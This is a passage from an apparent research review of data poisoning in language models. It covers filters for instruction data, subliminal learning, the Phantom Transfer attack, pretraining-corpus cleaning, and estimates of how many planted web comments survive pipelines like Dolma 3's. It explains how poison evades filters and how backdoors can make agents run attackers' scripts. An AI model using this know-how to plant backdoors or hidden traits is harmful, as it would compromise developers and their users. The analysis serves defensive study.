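The first stage selected the 20% of examples with the most influence, which contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack. Thota and Nilizadeh report a final recall of 84% to 94%, which is impossible if recall is measured against all the poison, because the second stage can only flag examples that the first selected. They may have calculated recall among the selected examples alone. For sentiment attacks on one model, 86% of the poison reached the second stage and the reported recall was 93%. Under that explanation, recall for all the poison would be about 80%.

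Another test used an attacker who spreads the poison evenly across examples with high, medium and low influence. Recall fell from 90% to 74%, while the share of behaviour repaired hardly changed, at 89%. The paper's introduction gives a lower range of 78% to 82% for repair under adaptive attacks, so the size of the effect on repair is unclear.

The two clean sets are a significant requirement. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that defenders who have none use training examples with low influence instead, but an attacker who spreads poison across all levels of influence would contaminate that set too.

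The second stage also checks for the same four kinds of manipulation that the researchers planted, and they acknowledge that other attacks may need new checks. These could be harder to design for instruction tuning, where a model learns to answer many kinds of requests, because there is often no source document to compare an answer with.

Unlearning saves little time on small models. Estimating influence and unlearning took 14 minutes each, while retraining took 18. For the larger language models, estimating influence took about three hours, but each round of unlearning then took eight minutes, compared with several hours to retrain.

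## Screening the data used to fine-tune language models

Instruction-tuning data consists of requests paired with the responses a model should learn to give. A request such as "suggest a film for the family" has thousands of acceptable responses, so a poisoned one is hard to spot.

Developers assemble fine-tuning datasets from older collections, the output of other language models and examples written by people, according to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026). A language model generated Alpaca, a widely used set of 52,000 instruction-response pairs. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that organisations also often rely on crowdsourcing or open-source communities, whose contributions are hard to vet.

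Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, describe two ways of collecting examples from the public. Contributors may submit whole conversations, which lets an attacker control both the request and the response, or the developer may keep people's conversations with its own chatbot, where an attacker writes only the requests. Poisoning can cause harm beyond bad text. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

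Clustering and spectral filters usually look for unusual examples within a class, but instruction data has no class labels. The filters developers can use on it mostly check single words, an example's position among other texts, or its meaning.

### Odd words and fluent triggers

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For n words it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ))

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to word i after reading the words before it. If each word in a ten-word sentence has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Inserting a nonsense word with a probability of one in a million raises it to about 53, if the other probabilities stay the same. Inserting an ordinary word with a probability of 1/50 raises it to less than 22.

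A filter called ONION looks for trigger words that don't fit their context. It deletes each word in turn and checks whether the text becomes much easier for a language model to predict. A 100-word example therefore takes about 100 extra passes through the model, although a small one is enough. An attacker can avoid the filter by choosing a trigger word that fits its context.

In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) built two attacks on text classifiers. In one, the word "fever" in a list of symptoms makes a model diagnose hypertension. In the other, the name of an invented social media app makes a model classify a user with a social media addiction as healthy.

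Their own filter, SCOUT, ignores how natural a word looks and measures what it does. It trains a small temporary classifier on the suspect data. For each word w in an example x with the target label c, it then calculates the word's saliency:

S(w, x) = f_c(x) − f_c(x without w)

where f_c is the classifier's score for label c. SCOUT averages this over all the examples with that label that contain the word. It deletes every such example that contains one of the highest-scoring words, discards the classifier and trains the real model on what is left. Training the classifier and scoring the words added 19% to 32% to the time of an ordinary training run.

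The table gives attack success on one small model, DistilBERT, averaged over poison rates of 5%, 8% and 10%. The first three attacks target a film review classifier.

| Trigger | No filter | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare letter combinations | 96% | 30% | 15% |
| A fixed sentence | 98% | 42% | 27% |
| Biblical writing style | 98% | 70% | 42% |
| Name of an invented app | 100% | 67% | 44% |
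| "Fever" | 94% | 73% | 31% |

SCOUT did better than ONION in every row, but each attack still worked against SCOUT at least 15% of the time. On some other models, a rival defence did better than SCOUT.

Harmless words can also have a high saliency. "Wonderful" pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" in clean reviews, and SCOUT removes the top few per cent of frequent words by saliency whether or not the data contains poison. Its main results include accuracy, which usually fell by only a point or two, but not the number of clean examples the filter deleted. An attacker might also keep each word's average saliency low by spreading the trigger over many different words. Afane and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

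The bigger obstacle for instruction tuning is that SCOUT needs a target label. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants the chatbot to say has no obvious output to measure saliency against. Afane and colleagues did test SCOUT on seven small medical chatbots that the attacker had trained to recommend a particular clinic whenever a patient mentioned eyesight. Attack success fell from 90% to 52% on the largest, which has a billion parameters, and from 100% to 23% on another.

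### Counting words, asking a model and rewriting everything

*Phantom Transfer* tests a much cheaper filter that only counts words. If f is a word's share of all the words in a dataset, the filter calculates

ratio(w) = f(w, suspect data) / (f(w, reference data) + 1/N)

where N is the size of the reference data. The 1/N prevents division by zero when the reference data lacks the word. Suppose a trigger word makes up 500 of every million words in the suspect data and never appears in a million words of reference data. Its ratio is 500, while the ratio for "the" should be about 1. The filter removes every example that contains a word above the threshold, which the defender sets so that the filter would remove at most 5% of another clean dataset.

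The reference data has to resemble the suspect data. If a developer compared medical conversations with general ones, the filter would flag ordinary medical terms.

Embedding filters use an existing text encoder to turn each request and response into a vector, then look for outliers among the vectors. The spectral and clustering filters can do this, and so can an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate each example from the rest. Unusual examples tend to be separated in fewer splits. These methods require one encoder pass per example and no training.

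A language model can also screen the data as a judge. The basic judge in *Phantom Transfer* first reads up to 1,000 random examples and describes any suspicious themes. It then reads every example separately and removes those that match. Screening all of Alpaca this way takes about 52,000 requests to the model. The first step can easily miss rare poison. If 100 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples were poisoned, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them. The oracle judge skips that step and is given a description of the attack and its target.

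Paraphrasing does not require identifying which examples are poisoned. A language model rewrites every response, which should destroy a signal that depends on exact wording. But rewriting can also damage good data. One request in the study asked for one of four fixed labels, and the paraphraser changed the valid answer "Possibly false" to "Could be false", which was not one of the four.

| Method | What it inspects | What the defender needs | Main cost |
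|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How well each word fits its context | A language model | One model pass per word |
| Word frequency | Words that are unusually common | Similar clean data | Counting |
| Token saliency | Words that push a model towards one output | The attacker's target output | 19% to 32% of a training run |
| Embedding outliers | Position among the other examples | A text encoder | One encoder pass per example |
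| Model judge | Meaning | A capable language model | One request per example |
| Paraphrasing | Nothing, as it rewrites every response | A capable language model | One request per example, and some spoiled responses |

### Attacks that these filters catch

*Phantom Transfer* first tests its filters on attacks from earlier research. In one dataset, the poisoned examples contained the odd trigger word "BadMagick". The basic word-frequency filter and the basic judge both caught all of them. The word filter removed none of the other examples, while the judge removed 6% of them, mostly because they were harmful for other reasons.

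Two other datasets, one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes, had no such giveaway. Both use narrow facts to change a model's behaviour more broadly. Training on the facts about Hitler, for example, leads a model to adopt his persona. The oracle judge caught all the poisoned examples in both datasets. The oracle word-frequency filter, which used a clean version of the same data as its reference, caught all of them in the Hitler dataset but none in the one about Israeli dishes.

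The researchers also rebuilt two attacks that hide a code in the choice between harmless answers. For each attack, they mixed 1,035 coded examples with 1,035 ordinary ones. A judge given the codebook removed all the coded examples and none of the ordinary ones.

A judge that checks for specific signs of poisoning can find examples that would look innocent to most readers, but in each of these cases the text contained such signs.

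### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to the trait. They call this subliminal learning. In their main experiments, a "teacher" model that favoured owls, or that behaved badly in a wide range of situations, wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, even after the researchers had removed any references to it.

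*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem from that work that partly explains this. If the student and the teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any text the teacher writes, whatever its content, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. As the student learns to imitate the numbers, it also becomes more like the teacher in other ways, because the two models have the same internal structure.

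The effect occurs with natural language as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model biased toward dolphins paraphrased ordinary text, and the researchers strictly checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Training on the paraphrases still raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points, and by 18 points when the text contradicted that preference.

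Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning and how general it is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it, in its title, to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Nature Asia, summarising the work of Cloud and colleagues, notes that the effect appeared mainly between matching models and that the traits were simple, such as a favourite animal or tree.

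Subliminal learning can happen without an attacker, since a developer could accidentally spread an unwanted trait by using one model to write training data for the next. The trait is just as hard to filter out whether it was spread deliberately or by accident. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried influence estimates, which don't depend on what the text means, and found that these were also unreliable. Ignoring selected words during training worked better than deleting whole examples.

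### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* turns this effect into an attack on instruction data. The poisoned responses come from a model with a hidden preference for a religion, a politician or a country, but contain no visible reference to it. Typical tasks are converting a temperature, defining an API in three words or putting a sentence into the passive. Unlike in the original experiments with numbers, the preference spread between unrelated models, for instance from Google's Gemma-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

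The researchers measured attack success with 50 questions such as "Name your favourite country". Models trained on clean responses named the attacker's choice 0.25% of the time on average. The table shows the results after each defence, across four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom) and four student models.

| Defence | Poisoned examples removed | Average attack success afterwards |
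|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1% to 5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3% to 5.4% | 53% |
| Model judge, basic | 0.1% to 1.2% | 53% |
| Model judge, oracle | 1.4% to 5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | None | 36% |

None of the word-frequency filters or judges removed more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and they removed a similar share of clean data. On a clean dataset made in the same way as the poisoned ones, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, several times the share the judge flagged in the poisoned datasets.

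The oracle judge appears to have been guessing from faint associations. It removed a response in the pro-British data that gave tea and rain as examples of liquids, and one in the pro-Reagan data that chose California for a holiday. Other responses of this kind may carry some of the signal, but deleting them hardly weakened the attack.

The judges' recall is low partly because the researchers, when making the data, had already used the same judge model to discard any response that showed a detectable liking for the target. A competent attacker would do this too, so the test is fair, but a stronger judge that the attacker had not used might find more of the poisoned examples.

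Paraphrasing was the only defence with a clear effect, but the models still named the attacker's choice more than a third of the time on average. Attack success after paraphrasing varied widely, and was 8% for Stalin on two of the models and 70% for Reagan on Gemma-3. Whatever carries the preference therefore seems to survive rewording at least in part, perhaps because it lies in the choice of facts, examples or tone.

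A classifier trained on labelled samples sorted examples into clean data and the four kinds of poison correctly 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing everything it flagged as poisoned stopped the Stalin attack completely on GPT-4.1 Mini, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. The poisoned text therefore differs statistically from clean text, but a real defender would have no labelled samples from which to learn the difference.

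### How far these results reach

Most of the datasets in these tests were 100% poisoned, so the results for the four embedding filters are less informative than they look. After activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE or an isolation forest, the attacks on GPT-4.1 Mini succeeded 30% to 82% of the time, compared with 46% to 76% without a defence. But these filters are designed for datasets in which poison is a minority, so they would fail on a fully poisoned set even if the poison were easy to tell from clean data. This does not explain failures by word-frequency filters and judges, because their standard of what is normal does not come from the dataset being screened.

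The triggered version of the attack is a better test in this respect, because half of its 50,000 examples were clean. It makes a model favour Catholicism mainly when a request mentions Reagan. The attack still worked after either oracle judging or paraphrasing.

The effect of this attack depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as one with 4,000 and 6,000, since both were 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. A single contributor to a large crowdsourced dataset therefore probably could not carry out this attack, but someone who publishes a whole dataset could, as could a compromised model that generates one. Developers can weaken the attack by mixing in clean data, if they have enough data they trust.

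The attack's effect is also unpredictable. In a wider test with 30 public figures, training made the largest Gemma-3 model at least ten percentage points more likely to name the chosen person for 11 of them, but raised the likelihood by two points or less for another 11. The smaller models showed increases for fewer figures.

All the main tests used very short responses, which suit only some products. The researchers trained most combinations of model, target and defence only once because of the cost. They thought the examples looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. People reading hundreds of responses side by side might notice a shared tone that a judge reading one at a time would miss.

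### Poison in crowdsourced conversations

Furukawa and Oprea tested filters on a more ordinary mixture of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones, a poison rate of 2%. The attacker wants the finished model to reveal questions that other people contributed, and so submits normal questions and answers on the subject, along with examples that teach the model to produce such questions on request. In one 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of training questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.4%.

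They tried three detectors of unusual text, applied to the requests, the responses and both together, and a language-model judge. They scored each with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best F1 score was 0.378, from the detector CVDD run on the responses alone, with 37% precision and 39% recall. CVDD caught 14% of the poison when run on requests and responses together, and none when run on requests alone. The judge caught 4%, and over 98% of what it flagged was clean. The three detectors even had the advantage of a threshold based on the true poison rate.

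Furukawa and Oprea did not retrain a model on the filtered data, but CVDD would probably not have stopped the attack. Removing 39 of the 100 poisoned examples would leave 61, and with only 50 the attacker recovered 8.8% of the questions from the same model, slightly more than with 100.

The figure of 4% is limited evidence about what judges can detect, because nobody had told this judge about the attack. It checked whether each example suited the task, answered the request and was safe. A request to invent a mathematics question, followed by a good question, passes all those checks, although it is odd in a set of problems and solutions. A judge given a description of the attack might well catch most of these examples, as the oracle judge did with several attacks in *Phantom Transfer*. Word-frequency ratios might also work, unless the attacker varied the wording of the requests.

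### Testing the finished model

A developer can also train on the data and examine the resulting model. *Phantom Transfer* asked its models plain questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had another model judge the answers. The judge flagged the model with the simple pro-Reagan attack as suspicious in 100% of evaluations, but it also flagged a clean model in 30%. This method did much worse on the triggered version, because the preference stays mostly hidden until somebody mentions Reagan. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over several turns, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores for both versions of the attack.

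Ordinary tests of ability might have provided another clue. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean responses and 23% to 36% after training on its poisoned ones. The difference was smaller when GPT-4.1 had written the responses. A real developer would have no clean version for comparison and might blame the drop on the short answers.

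Other tests compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents a method for finding poison that makes a model add the attacker's chosen content to its responses on one kind of task, such as writing short verse, without a trigger word. *PoisonForge* (2026), the benchmark it uses, describes such examples as indistinguishable from harmless ones. The method finds the three tasks on which the model's predictions have changed most, then searches the fine-tuned model's responses for words or phrases that recur but never appear in the original model's responses.

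The detector was tested on 216 poisoned models and reportedly raised few false alarms on clean ones. By design, it raises an alarm only when the same content appears in at least 60% of the responses to a task, so it misses weaker attacks. It would probably also miss a general bias in favor of a country, since a model can express that without repeating any phrase.

Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, targets hidden traits of that sort. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare how the weights change. Each task changes the weights differently, while the trait should push them in much the same direction every time. Exaggerating that direction makes the model bring up the trait even when asked about something else, so the defender can identify it without guessing it beforehand. Removing the direction suppressed the trait with almost no loss of performance.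 So far they have shown this only for animal preferences, and the defender needs several varied datasets from the same teacher.

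## What ordinary cleaning removes from web text

A language model can read every example in a fine-tuning set of 50,000. Pretraining corpora contain billions of documents, so developers clean them with tools that need much less computation. These tools discard most of the text they process and may remove some poisoned examples, although nobody designed them to find an attacker.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe one such pipeline in detail. Their corpus, Dolma 3, is public, and 97% of its documents are web pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. They prepared these pages in six steps:

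1. **Crawl.** They took 104 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, with 252.6 billion documents in total.
2. **Text extraction.** A program turns the code of each page into plain text. The one they used, Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, can also strip out menus, sidebars, footers and some advertisements.
3. **Rule-based filters.** These remove spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. The length rules alone removed 40% of all documents.
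4. **Language identification.** A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the pipeline drops pages below 0.65. This left 38.7 billion documents.
5. **Deduplication.** Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving 9.7 billion.
6. **Quality classifier.** Another small classifier scores how closely a page resembles chatbot conversations, instruction data and plain-language explanations. The final training mix leaves out the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on each topic and can repeat the best ones up to seven times.

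None of these steps checks whether a page is true or who wrote it. Running the rules and classifiers cost about $11,300, or one dollar for every 22 million documents, which is far too little for a careful reading of each one. The last step could help an attacker, since poison on a highly rated page might appear seven times in the training mix.

### Planting comments in a simulation

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would reach a training corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities that the text passes each stage between a web page and the corpus. They studied public comments because attackers can use automated browsers to post them on many sites they don't own.

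The researchers worked on stored pages from one Common Crawl snapshot to avoid harming real sites. They replaced existing comments with poisoned questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's tools.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
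| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality threshold | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The paper's introduction reports the result as 0.15%, but multiplying the stages gives 0.13%. For comparison, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, which an attacker could also edit, supply 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3's pool.

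The two percentages have different denominators, which makes the comments look less important than they are. The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus. Dolma 3's rules and language filter kept about 15% of crawled pages, and its quality cut-off keeps 60% of those. An attacker who reached every page with comments would have poisoned roughly 1.5% of the pages that pass these filters. That is the share exposed to poisoning, and a real attacker would poison less because no one could reach every page.

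### How many comments an attacker would need

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 poisoned documents. At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus.

That assumes the attacker picks pages blindly. Anyone can see whether a page has comments, and an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. Choosing pages in English would reduce the number to about 2,600, if English pages pass the other stages at the average rate.

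Other obstacles raise the number. The 3.4% includes all pages where Graf and colleagues detected comments, whether or not a stranger could post there. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% let people post without an account. The researchers successfully automated posting on their own copy of WordPress, the most common platform, with its default settings, but real sites may have spam filters or moderators, and a comment has to stay up until the next crawl.

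It is also uncertain whether 250 surviving comments would be enough, because a short comment at the bottom of a long page may have a weaker effect than the purpose-made documents that Souly and colleagues used.

### Why the filters miss planted comments

The three filters kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same kind of page with its original comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. The filters score whole pages, so adding 37 words to a long article barely changes its score.

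Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had passed, but the comments did not survive significantly more often. One comment that passed contained the claim that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page's quality score was about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

Deduplication did not change survival either, but this is weak evidence because the researchers scanned about 182,000 pages from a single snapshot, which would contain few copies of the same page. In the real Dolma 3, deduplication across all 104 snapshots removed 75% of the remaining documents.

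Even so, full deduplication might not remove many planted comments. A new comment makes a page differ from its older copies, and when Dolma 3's tools find near-copies, they keep the most recent one. The pass that cuts repeated passages ignores anything under 500 bytes, and a 37-word comment is about 220 bytes. An attacker could probably post the same comment on thousands of pages without triggering that pass, unless the text around the comment was repeated too.

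Text extraction is a more promising stage for removing comments. Resiliparse and Trafilatura, another common extractor, both have a setting to include or exclude comment sections. Excluding them would remove much of this poison, but also all the legitimate discussion in them.

Extraction can completely block a route for poisoned text, as it does with advertisements. An attacker can buy advertising space on thousands of sites at once, so Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts and Common Crawl does not run them. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Most advertisements appeared in separate frames, whose text is not part of the page, and none of the text outside those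 frames came from an advertiser.

### What survives rewriting

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the quality filter. They split each page into paragraphs and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia.

| Type of poison | What had to survive | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
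| Repeating an instruction after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Content of the answer | 70.0% |
| False or biased claim | The claim | 65.3% |

A paraphrasing model removes nonsense and odd repetition but is meant to preserve meaning, including any false claims. Paraphrasing therefore defends well against backdoors that need an exact string but poorly against propaganda. A backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase might survive more often than one triggered by a meaningless string of letters. Harmful answers that lose their trigger could still teach a model trained on them to behave badly, though probably not in the way the attacker planned.

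The same researchers tested whether biased claims in training data affect a model. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text mixed with such claims, for example that Boeing is better than Airbus. With 0.001% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% without poison. Most of the effect disappeared after fine-tuning on clean conversations, when the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%.

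For a model of that size, 0.001% of the tokens is about 10,000 comments, and an attacker would have to post on roughly 260,000 pages to get that many through. In a training mix as large as Dolma 3's, the same share would be 1.2 million comments, which would take about 30 million posts. Nobody has settled whether biased claims in web text work like backdoors, where the number of poisoned examples mattered, or like the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, where their share did, so it is unclear which estimate is closer.

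### Results from other pipelines

HALFLIFE's estimate comes from one snapshot and one pipeline, and other developers make different choices. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same pages through three text extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. Filtering rules also discard good text. In *Nemotron-CC* (2024), they removed 18.1% of the tokens that a quality classifier had rated highly.

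*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested text that opponents of AI already serve to web crawlers. A service called Poison Fountain generates plausible documentation and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages of incoherent text. The researchers ran this material through their reconstructions of the pipelines behind three public corpora.

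| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The share of Poison Fountain text that survived cleaning varied by a factor of about 500 between pipelines. Where little survived, most removals came from a single rule that requires most words to contain a letter, not from detection of the errors. FineWeb's filters removed an even larger share of the genuine documentation than of the Poison Fountain text. The unfiltered pages had a low survival rate largely because only 28% of them were in English.

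Formatting had a large effect too. Zhang and colleagues made their own pages of incoherent text, and 91.9% of them passed FineWeb's filters. When they left out the punctuation at the end of each paragraph, only 16.4% passed.

Code passed much more easily. The filters for StarCoder2, a family of code models, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of the poisoned code and in 65.2% of the sampled files that passed the filters. These results apply only if somebody uploads the code to a public repository, since StarCoder2's developers did not collect code from ordinary web pages.

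Zhang and colleagues also searched for this material in FineWeb, a corpus that was already public. Two of the Common Crawl snapshots used to build FineWeb contained 36 pages from a Nepenthes maze. The reconstructed pipeline had kept 3.0% of such pages, so about one of the 36 should remain in FineWeb. The search found one in the released data for those snapshots.

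## Detecting a few hundred poisoned documents among billions

### Where the figure of 250 comes from

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor but 100 cannot. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, repeating every combination of settings with three random seeds. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens.

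Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. After training, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, and 250 documents produced an increase of over 200 at every model size. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

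The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, it made a fine-tuned chatbot comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These are all simple behaviours, and a perplexity filter should easily catch random tokens. An attacker who has to write plausible documents might need more than 250 of them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, and the pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning in the researchers' limited tests.

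A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned data, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's script. The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary changelogs or forum answers and stated that this was the command to use with the trigger.

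The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents, were poisoned. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. For 93% of prompts with such a path, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. Another trigger, a rare string of punctuation, worked on only 10.5% of prompts. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the punctuation trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts.

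Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger with so few documents. They also kept the corpus size fixed, so their results cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents mattered.

The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer could not rely on a drop in quality as a warning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the loss of general quality as a power of the poisoned share of tokens. Under that model, the loss would be very small at these rates, but the paper does not measure backdoors.

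### One billion documents, 250 of them poisoned

Suppose a corpus has a billion clean documents and an attacker adds 250 poisoned ones. A filter with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would be far better than most of those tested on language-model data. The table shows how this filter would perform against the 250 poisoned documents and against 100 times as many.

| | 250 planted | 25,000 planted |
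|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents removed | 247 or 248 | 24,750 |
| Poisoned documents left | 2 or 3 | 250 |
| Clean documents removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flags that are correct | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 41 |

Such a filter would probably protect the model from the first attack. The two or three poisoned documents left would be far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments, and even 60% recall would have reduced 250 documents to 100. Losing a million clean documents would do little harm, since they are only 0.1% of the corpus, but it could matter if most of them came from one small language or subject.

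An attacker who needs 250 surviving documents would have to plant about 25,000 to get that many on average. The attack would still fall short about half the time, and a 95% chance of success would take nearly 28,000. Ordinary cleaning makes the attack harder still. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, the attacker would have to post on about 19 million randomly chosen pages to get 25,000 documents into the corpus, or on 630,000 if they chose only pages with comments.

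This assumes that the filter is equally likely to miss any poisoned document, independently of the others. Suppose instead that 1% of the poisoned documents in the test were changelogs and the rest were gibberish, and that the filter missed all the changelogs and caught all the gibberish. Its recall would still be 99%, but an attacker who wrote only changelogs would need just 250 documents. The attacker could discover this weakness by trying different kinds of text on a similar filter.

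### Why a flag is poor evidence of an attack

The same filter would be nearly useless for finding out whether anyone had poisoned the corpus. It would flag about a million documents even in a clean corpus, and that number would vary by about a thousand by chance, so 247 extra flags would not stand out. At one minute per flagged document, a person would need about 17,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work, to check them all.

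A second filter would help if it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes. Running it on the documents the first filter flagged would leave about 1,000 clean ones and 245 poisoned ones, so about one in five would be poisoned. The developer could delete everything the first filter flagged and investigate only the documents that both flagged. An investigator could also look for a string that many of these documents share, because documents poisoned to create the same backdoor usually have something in common.

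Training a small model on a suspicious group of documents to see what it learns may not expose the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The prompts all mentioned Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

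A possible explanation is that clean examples provide a contrast. If every example has both the name and the number task, the model can learn to associate the German with the task. Seeing the same task without the name or the German teaches it that the German depends on the name. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poison, so it may be weaker in a varied web corpus.

Planting more documents makes an attack easier to notice, as the table shows. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) describe a similar trade-off for image models, where more poison makes a backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect. They define repair and detection as separate contests between attacker and defender, and argue that judging an attack on only one underestimates the defender.

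### The calculation in *AI Integrity*

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, makes a similar calculation for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. It assumes that an attack needs 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each to survive filtering. The attacker would have to plant 29 million poisoned tokens if the filter had 99% recall, and 287 million if it had 99.9% recall.

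With an extraordinarily accurate filter in place, an attacker would need to plant 250,000 documents, a thousand times as many as without one. Those documents contain 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the corpus, and some researchers conclude from this small share that even such a filter lets enough poison through. But whether planting that many documents is a serious obstacle depends on how easily the attacker can publish text that reaches the corpus, not on the size of the corpus.

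Their calculation assumes no false positives, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If all documents were 1,150 tokens long, the corpus would contain 87 billion of them. A filter with a 0.1% false positive rate would remove 87 million clean documents, and if 250 documents were poisoned, only about one flag in 350,000 would be correct. As the corpus grows, the filter removes the same share of clean data, but each flagged document is less likely to be poisoned.

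### What it costs to examine each document

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail about computing for a rough comparison. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 410 million web documents, then for a shorter phase on other data. The table uses their average document length of about 1,220 tokens and the speed of their H100 processors during training.

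| Method | Trillion operations per document | H100 hours per billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and very small classifiers | Almost none | None (about $45 of computing) |
| Small neural classifier | 2 | 1,000 |
| Text embedding | About 2 | 1,000, plus the search for neighbours |
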